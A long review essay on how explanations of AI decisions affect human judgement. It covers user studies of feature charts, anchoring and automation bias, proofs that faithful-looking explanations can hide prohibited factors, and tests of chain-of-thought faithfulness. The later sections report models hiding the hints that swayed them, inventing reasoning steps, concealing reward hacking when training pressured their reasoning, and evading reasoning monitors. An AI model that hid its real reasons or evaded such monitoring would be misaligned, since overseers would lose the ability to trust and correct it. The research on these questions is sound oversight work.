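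Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same models and tools. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

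Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described the score on charts explaining a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for charts of the whole model. About half did not understand the scores at all. Some data scientists in the first part of the study had trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

People who used the GAM, the readable model, answered more factual questions about the charts correctly and reported less mental effort than people who used SHAP. More experienced respondents read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model, though the links between experience and scepticism were weak.

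The study shows that people with technical training can misread a detailed explanation without realising it. It does not show that the charts made data scientists worse at finding faults, because it had no group that worked without a tool. The survey also gave people the results of common checks instead of letting them explore the data themselves.

### Later studies of how much to show

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) is the closest to an outside replication of the apartment study. Its 796 participants, from the same website, looked at explanations of two models of Airbnb prices and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. The explanations were bar charts of the 1 to 19 most influential features, and the number shown had no detectable effect on people's choices. People whose charts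 contained random numbers chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 62% for SHAP and 51% for one of the readable linear models. Choosing between models is a different task from correcting a single prediction, so this study neither confirms nor contradicts the result for apartment 12.

A more recent experiment recreated the broken leg problem with a language model. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict which applicants a company had hired. For the first 20 applicants, participants saw the same two ratings as the AI, for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a personality fit rating, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

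| AI reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI when people knew more than it did | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often and benefited less from information that only they had. They may have gained less partly because they started out more accurate, since reasoning also slightly improved accuracy on the first 20 applicants, when relying on the AI was sensible. People agreed with the AI about equally often whether they saw one line of reasoning (the brief version) or three (the extensive version). This is hard to explain by overload, which should get worse as the text gets longer.

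Everyone in the hiring experiment made a decision before seeing the AI's advice, and the harm remained. Making an estimate first had seemed to protect people in the third apartment experiment, but those participants priced every apartment before they heard about the model. Participants in the hiring experiment already knew about the AI and alternated between making their own decisions and seeing its advice.

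Showing people how a model works can also make them follow it less. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company that compared a model employees could inspect with one they could not. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Kellogg works, employees accepted advice more often from the model they could not inspect, which was harder to question. People who know a business may find more to dispute in a model than people pricing apartments online do, and they can be wrong to overrule it.

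The clearest signs of overload come from ratings of the long reasoning that some language models write before they answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people reasoning in one of four forms. Participants rated the raw text from the model DeepSeek R1 at 4.65 for mental demand (lower is better), compared with 2.87 for summaries of it. The raw text was also rated the hardest of the four to follow. The study did not test whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones.

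*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* did test this, also with DeepSeek R1, and here more detail seems to have helped. High school graduates judged the model's answers, half of which were wrong, to Indian engineering entrance exam questions that most of them could not solve.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
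| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

The study concludes that reasoning of this kind is persuasive without being informative, but its figures are more favorable. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers and no more wrong ones, so their discernment improved. However, the reasoning did not help them reject wrong answers, and with 25 people in each group, each judging eight answers, the differences could easily be due to chance.

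The arrangement of the reasoning may matter as much as its length. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, including a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem split into smaller ones. Some of the texts contained a single inserted error. People preferred the plans and the split problems, but found errors better in the plain steps. They also mistook correct reasoning for wrong more often when it came in the formats they preferred. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which also used flawed reasoning, found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and that they were poor at noticing missing steps.

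Some details do help people correct a model. In interviews for *Comparables XAI*, people estimated values such as house prices using an AI's prediction and similar past cases. Less technical participants struggled when the explanation included the factors of a linear model. But some noticed that the AI had erred in the same direction on several of the similar cases. One participant saw that it had priced all the comparable houses too low, so they raised the estimate for the new house.

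## How explanations trigger mental shortcuts

In the hiring experiment, one line of reasoning had about the same effect as three, so too much detail can't fully explain why people accept an AI's mistakes. Another reason may be that people often don't weigh an explanation's content. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that developers assume people will digest everything in an explanation, but people tend to rely on heuristics, or quick rules of thumb, because these save effort. Applying a heuristic to a case it doesn't fit can lead to a cognitive bias.

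Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022), in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, mapped these biases by reviewing 37 papers selected from 285. They found that biases influence how researchers design explanations and can distort the user studies that test them. Explanations can also weaken some biases and strengthen others. For example, they can temper users' overly high expectations of a system before they use it, but can also encourage users to rely on it too much.

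The map is more useful for identifying what might go wrong than for estimating how often it does. It lists 53 biases, more than the number of papers reviewed, according to Brand's 2023 summary of the review. Where a paper did not name a bias, the reviewers identified one themselves, using existing classifications, surveys and general knowledge. Some entries therefore depend on the reviewers' interpretation of experiments that tested something else.

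### Anchoring on the system's answer

A loan officer who sees "risk of default: 60%" before opening an applicant's file may settle on a higher figure than one who reads the file first. This effect is called anchoring, and it may also have played a role in the apartment experiments. The officer assumes the truth is near 60% and adjusts from there, which leads to a poor estimate if the system's figure is far off. A list of contributions that add up to 60% probably encourages anchoring, because it explains that figure and gives the officer no other to consider.

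*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an AI's estimates influenced 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates to help them. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, and the AI's influence grew when time was short.

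Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but it could also be a sensible use of advice. They note that people should generally give about half the weight to well-intentioned advice that is independent of their own estimate, but usually give it only about 30%. The experts also performed better overall with the AI. To tell anchoring from sensible averaging, researchers could show some experts a number that has nothing to do with the image. Tversky and Kahneman used irrelevant numbers when they first demonstrated anchoring in 1974.

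### Reading less when the system agrees

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. Suppose an officer plans to refuse an applicant and sees "missed payments" on the system's list of reasons. The officer takes this as support and doesn't check the bank record, which shows no missed payments. If the system had recommended approval, the same officer might have searched its reasons for mistakes.

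In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare several forms of explanation, but found that people may pay little attention to explanations at all. Participants looked at data about Portuguese university students, such as their grades, family background and debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw no explanation. The others saw which data had mattered most to the AI, as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

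Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the bar charts and texts, and 87% of the people shown it did not follow it. This was the easiest question, and the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. Some participants may also have read it but been reluctant to give an answer they knew was wrong.

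The decision times are better evidence. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. When the AI agreed with them, they made their final choice in about half the time they took when it disagreed. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but so would a reasonable wish to save time once the decision seems settled. Either way, people who skip the explanation will miss any clue in it that they and the AI are both wrong.

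People who saw text explanations took four times as long to make their final choice as people who saw no explanation, and those who saw bar charts took about three times as long. Both groups also changed their minds more often when the AI disagreed with them. However, the researchers tested these two forms in a later round, with a different AI from the one used for highlights, so differences between these forms and highlights may partly reflect differences between the rounds.

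Conversational explanations may encourage confirmation bias because users choose the questions. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) argues that people bring their own beliefs and goals to language models and ask leading questions. An officer who types "Why is this applicant a bad risk?" is likely to get reasons for only one side.

### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, as when an officer refuses a good applicant because the system recommended refusal, and errors of omission, as when an officer overlooks a forged payslip because the system raised no alert. Explanations may help with errors of commission by giving people something to check, but they can do little about errors of omission if the system gives no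 explanation when it raises no alert.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve users' accuracy or reduce automation bias. Very technical or overly simple explanations may even reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

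In the pathology experiment, automation bias meant abandoning a correct estimate for an incorrect one from the AI. This happened about 7% of the time, within the 6% to 11% range from earlier studies in other medical fields. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Advice can have a strong effect even without an explanation. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants could ask the model directly. Later experiments used answers it had already given, nearly all wrong.

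The table shows how often people declined to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". In the versions with money at stake, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | How people got the AI's advice | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
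| 1b | Stored answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | Stored answers, on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | Stored answers, on request | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Stored answers, shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. So besides filling gaps in their knowledge, the AI replaced some answers they would have got right. In experiment 2, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. With money at stake, people who had the AI answered more accurately, and they asked for its advice less often when they had the choice. Even so, they declined to answer far less often than people without it.

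The AI's answers contained almost no reasoning. Most only made a claim, such as that the team wore blue, though a few added supporting detail, for example that a hairstyle was popular in the 1930s, when the film was set. A confident answer was therefore enough to stop most people from saying "I don't know". Researchers could wrongly credit this effect to explanations if their study had no advice-only group. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test the same answers with fuller reasons, so their experiments can't show whether an explanation would have made people more cautious or less.

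### Treating any explanation as a sign of competence

People may infer that a system is competent because it gives reasons. The 2024 survey of user studies lists this association between explanations and competence as a possible cause of excessive trust. The association is unreliable because an explanation method can produce a neat chart for a wrong output as easily as for a right one. Citations may have a similar effect. Spillner and colleagues remark that, in their experience with language models, people often notice that there is a source but pay less attention to what it contains.

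Researchers can test this with an uninformative explanation, or placebo. Dinu and colleagues included one in their experiment on Airbnb prices, in which people had to pick the more accurate of two models. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles model had scored higher in earlier tests, but the New York model was better at the actual task of pricing New York listings. Each participant made ten such comparisons.

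The placebo group saw bar charts of random numbers. The other groups saw charts in the same style, with importance scores from SHAP or from a readable linear model, either ridge or lasso. Some participants saw charts based on 19 features of each listing, and others saw charts based on 27.

| Source of the bar charts | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
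| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, people who saw SHAP charts chose correctly 19.5 percentage points more often than chance, but only 9.3 points more often than a placebo group who saw charts of random numbers. People who saw charts from the linear models did worse than the placebo group. Dinu and colleagues suggest that the placebo group may have picked whichever model showed the smaller error, although the instructions told them not to rely on this. That strategy would have given the right answer in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, very close to the placebo group's scores.

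This placebo shows how much an explanation's content contributed, but not whether merely seeing a chart made people more trusting, because every group saw one.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations of electricity forecasts with placebo text. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and the placebo text raised confidence about as much as the real explanations did. The judges were the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the study is only indirect evidence about people. Lukassen and colleagues also cite research by Shymanski and colleagues, in which human users found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

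People do not accept just any reason, though. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had a language model give moral advice with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving none, and absurd ones may have made it less persuasive. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, some participants said that logical fallacies in an explanation helped them judge whether to trust the system. People may therefore notice a plainly bad explanation but not examine one that seems good enough.

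### Feeling that one has understood

People often think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect in people who had seen explanations of an AI. These people felt they understood the AI but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. The data scientists who felt confident about their charts but missed most of the planted faults may have had the same illusion.

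Short, general explanations may be especially likely to make people overestimate how well they understand a decision. A loan applicant who reads "your existing debts are high and your record shows missed payments" may feel they understand the refusal. But they can't tell from this whether halving their debts would have been enough to get the loan, and they may not notice that until someone asks.

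*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) reports that even scientifically accurate videos can make learners overestimate how much they have understood. It suggests following videos with learning tasks that show people what they have missed. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that adding material to an explanation may increase trust without improving understanding or performance. A simulation task can reveal that users have overestimated their understanding, but on a satisfaction questionnaire their false confidence would look like success.

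### Differences between users

Professional experience seems to protect somewhat against automation bias. Pathology experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. These are correlations, and Romeo and Conti note that experienced users can still show automation bias.

Experience with AI had mixed effects in Spillner's study. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their first choice.

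| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all groups | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 points |
| AI experience, all groups | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 points |
| No AI experience, text explanations | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| AI experience, text explanations | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People with experience were more sceptical, which protected them from some bad advice but also led them to reject some good advice. With bar charts, however, experienced people switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). Spillner and colleagues compared these rates without a formal test, and some must come from small numbers of cases.

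People also differ in their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Cau and Spano studied this in AI-assisted loan decisions and recommend matching the style of explanation to the user's personality, way of thinking and task. *Imperfections of XAI*, a study of 136 people, likewise found that the effect of an explanation's form depended on people's cognitive style, but describes its evidence as a first step.

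### When a shortcut is reasonable

Relying on a shortcut can be sensible if the system is usually right and checking it takes much effort. Bertrand and colleagues often prefer the word "heuristic" to "bias" because these habits are not always mistakes. Spillner's results support this view: participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% with the AI's help, while the AI was right on 11 of the 15 students (73%). Someone who accepted every suggestion without reading the explanation would have done about as well as the average participant did with the AI's help.

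Participants may also have had good reason to spend less time on explanations when the AI agreed with them. If the AI's mistakes had been unrelated to their own, an answer they agreed on would have been right about 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI would have been right only about 59% of the time, so an explanation had more chance of changing the outcome. In practice, agreed answers are probably right less often than this, because people and AI systems may find the same cases difficult.

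The film experiments are harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, but argue that this can't explain their results because the advice was nearly always wrong. However, participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, so those who usually got correct answers from AI had some reason to expect them here too. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether AI advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much when it is usually right.

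A shortcut that works on average can fail when someone's job is to catch the exceptions. The European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to detect a system's errors and depart from its output, and to be aware of the risk of trusting it too much, according to *Believing or doubting*, an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority. An overseer who approves everything will be right as often as the system is but will never correct it. CNIL adds that research has found people both rejecting algorithms and accepting them too readily, so training overseers only to be suspicious could lead them to overrule good advice.

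## Explanations that match the model's outputs but hide its reasons

An overseer who reads every explanation carefully can still miss a fault that the explanations leave out. Measuring fidelity, or how well an explanation predicts the system's outputs, may not reveal the omission. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) proved in *How do I fool you?* that a high-fidelity explanation need not describe the system's reasons. They also found that most law students would trust a model that used race and gender if such an explanation left those factors out.

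### A perfect match with the wrong reason

The proof needs only two features, one that users accept as a basis for decisions and one they would prohibit. Suppose a lender gives each customer a repayment score and a neighbourhood score that happen to be equal. The lender's system approves anyone whose neighbourhood score is at least zero. According to the explanation, it approves anyone whose repayment score is at least zero.

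| Customer | Repayment score | Neighbourhood score | System's decision | Explanation's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.2 | Approve | Approve |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | Approve | Approve |
| C | −0.4 | −0.4 | Refuse | Refuse |
| D | −1.5 | −1.5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Test case, not a real customer | 0.8 | −0.8 | Refuse | Approve |

Lakkaraju and Bastani call the acceptable feature x₁ and the prohibited one x₂. The system B approves when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation E predicts approval when x₁ ≥ 0. Since x₁ = x₂ in every case, E always matches B and has 100% fidelity, even though B never uses x₁.

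The test case exposes the error because its two scores differ. Fidelity is an average over real customers, so a case that never occurs among them cannot lower it. Comparing explanations only on real customers therefore gives no reason to prefer the true one.

Real features seldom match perfectly, but a close match is enough. If the two scores fell on the same side of zero for 97 customers in 100, the false explanation would still have a fidelity of 97%. Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem gives a general condition. An unacceptable system has an acceptable-looking explanation if:

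L + 2R + A ≤ T

L is the error of the best explanation that may use any feature. R is how often the system's output differs from that of the best substitute that avoids prohibited features. A is the extra error from describing that substitute in acceptable terms, and T is the largest error that users will tolerate. If L and R are each 1%, A is 0.5% and T is 5%, the left side is 3.5% and the condition holds. R is small when the prohibited feature can be predicted from other features, as ethnicity may be from a postcode. The theorem assumes that users judge an explanation only by its fidelity and the features it names.

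### Law students and a biased bail model

The user study concerned bail, where American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two facts the students most wanted to include, and was correct for 83% of defendants.

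Next, 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it. Each student said, yes or no, whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Names race and gender | Names jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
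| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations would have passed a fidelity check. The one that named race and gender scored only 0.7 percentage points higher on fidelity than the most trusted one. The researchers had warned students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the reasons students gave for their answers still depended mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender.

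With about ten people in each group, the first two percentages probably represent one person each, and the true figure behind the 70% could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The gap between 10% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could be. The study measured what students said about trust, not how they would have used the model in a bail decision. Asking them beforehand which facts to exclude may have primed them to look for race and gender.

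The other six students could query the model, for example about how its predictions worked for defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to show that interactive explanations solve the problem of omitted factors.

### When a language model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This text comes from the system itself rather than from a separate explanation model, and it can help produce the answer because each new word depends on the words before it. It can still be unfaithful by including reasons that played no part in the answer or omitting ones that did. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes an instruction that warns models against both faults.

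Researchers often look for omissions in a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning probably omits what changed the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early test in which the correct option always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, but their reasoning never mentioned the order. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two newer models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

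Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, not counting a variant that only reordered the options. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

These figures depend heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied several methods to the same 10,276 cases. In a strict one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. A looser method searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

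| Hint | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
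| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion nearly always appeared in the reasoning, but the strict judge found that only about half the texts relied on it. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B placing first of 12 under the looser method and seventh under the strict one.

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8% under the strict judge, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to acknowledge, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Some omissions may also be false alarms, because some models may have switched to the hinted answer by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can answer the same question differently from run to run, and Young ran each question only once without a hint.

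Users may see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, though a short answer may leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer gets a less faithful account.

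A model's written reasoning can also include steps made up to fit an answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, with an intermediate value of 0.8. The researchers traced its internal steps and found that it had worked backward from 4, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to that answer.

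### Loan decisions with one detail changed

A lender would care more about ordinary details of an application than about planted hints, which are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, along with hiring and university admission cases. Another language model read a few applications and suggested details that might affect decisions, then produced two versions of each application that differed only in one detail, such as the applicant's religion.

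They flagged a detail if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the responses in cases where the decision changed. For loans, they found the following hidden influences.

| Detail | Version with more approvals | Models affected | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| English | Proficient | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
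| Tone of the application | Formal | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ethnicity | Minority | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Religion | Minority | 1 of 7 | 3.7 points |

In one pair of applications, adding a sentence about religion led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve a loan that it otherwise refused. The stated reason for the refusal was that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was too serious to overlook, while the stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither response mentioned religion, so a loan officer who read only one of them would have seen an ordinary argument about debt.

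Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. The changed versions may have differed in unintended ways, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed details. But the count of hidden influences may be too low, because reasoning that dismissed a detail as irrelevant counted as citing it. A model that wrote "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting" would not be counted as hiding the detail's influence, even if the detail had affected its decision.

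### Training that hides shortcuts

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Models sometimes learn to reward hack, which means earning rewards through shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job. If a developer penalises signs of shortcuts in the written reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

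Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that acted directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so someone relying on the reasoning to catch shortcuts would have missed more than a third of them by the end.

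In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning was the cause, although the size of the effect may differ in larger runs.

The effect resembles the one Herman feared from user ratings, but it comes from training pressure rather than readers' tastes. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's policy of not training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

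Training can also encourage disclosure. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge when hints influenced it, then rewarded it in further training for following misleading hints. Afterward, only 6% of its responses exploited a hint without mentioning it, compared with 88% for a model that skipped the first stage. However, the model acknowledged the influence of hints 94% of the time, which implies that it still followed them in nearly every response.

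### Why imperfect reasoning can still be useful

An explanation that omits a small influence may still describe most of what determines a model's decisions. If religion changes four loan decisions in a hundred, an explanation based on debt and income could help someone predict the other 96.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which scores explanations by how much they improve an observer's predictions, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real data on subjects such as heart disease and employees leaving their jobs. Five other language models acted as observers and predicted each model's answer to one case from its answer to the other. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

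(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Observers also predicted a model's answers better with its own explanation than with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but it suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about that model that another model's explanation does not.

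Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men.

People might gain more or less from the explanations than these observers did. The models also had no obvious incentive to hide their reasons, unlike the model in Google's training run.

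A model's reasoning may be more trustworthy when the model can't solve the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. Similarly, Mowshowitz's review of Gemini 4 Argon reports that the model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. On easier tasks, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing long after. Arcuschin and colleagues add that even necessary reasoning can be incomplete. A model may need to write out its calculation of a borrower's debts and still let the borrower's religion affect the decision.

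### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

The most direct test is to change one input and compare the decisions and explanations before and after. If changing the postcode turns an approval into a refusal, a faithful explanation should mention the postcode. The test can also start from the explanation. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factors that were decisive according to the model's reasoning and checking whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. If the applicant's debts are given as the only reason for refusing a loan, removing them should lead to approval.

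A third test alters the model's reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier work that removed steps or made the model answer early, to see whether it needed the reasoning. Its own experiments insert errors and check whether they affect what follows. For example, if an inserted error doubles a loan applicant's debts and the model still approves the loan, the stated figure probably had little effect on the decision. This test shows whether the reasoning influences the answer, but it cannot reveal other influences that the reasoning leaves out.

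Each test needs repeated runs because a model's answers vary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated the effect of this variation by running two models many times. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have achieved only 77.8% of the possible improvement. With the model's actual explanations, the figure was 35.6%, so randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

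Researchers can also find only the influences they think to test. Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method on a model with secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and it caught 85% of the hidden biases. But all of those biases were on its list of things to test, and it would have missed any bias that neither a person nor a language model had suggested.

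## What persuasive wording by language models does to decisions

A language model can word the same decision in many ways. For the same score of 27, it could write to the refused loan applicant, "Your debts and missed payments may make this loan hard to afford", or "Your debts and missed payments leave no doubt that you cannot afford this loan". The second version sounds surer but gives a loan officer no more evidence about whether the applicant would repay. Wording can therefore affect people whether or not the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. Users of language models read such explanations all the time. According to *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), many models answer a question, explain the answer and then repeat it.

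### Neutral, persuasive and extreme explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how the tone of an explanation affects decisions. Half of their 320 participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than a set amount, equivalent to about $108,000 today. The other half judged whether a school student had passed a class. Everyone saw the facts of each case and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants got no explanation, and the rest got one that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

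In one case, GPT-4o predicted that a 28-year-old executive who worked 28 hours a week earned more than the threshold. Its neutral explanation acknowledged that she worked less than full-time and suggested that bonuses could make up for it. The extreme version called her "a beacon of success and prosperity" and her short hours "a strategic choice". The three styles were similar in length and reading difficulty, and the researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction each time.

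Each participant judged 20 cases, rated their confidence in each decision and then learned whether they had been right. The explanations appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping them. GPT-4o was right on about 67–69% of the student cases and 72–76% of the income cases in the sets from which the researchers drew.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive text would increase reliance on the AI, reduce accuracy and weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Reliance differed between the four groups, but not in the order they expected. Neither accuracy nor its link with confidence differed reliably between the groups.

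| What people saw | Reliance compared with prediction alone | People who were more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | – | 24 of 80 (30.0%) |
| Neutral explanation | Significantly higher | 25 of 80 (31.2%) |
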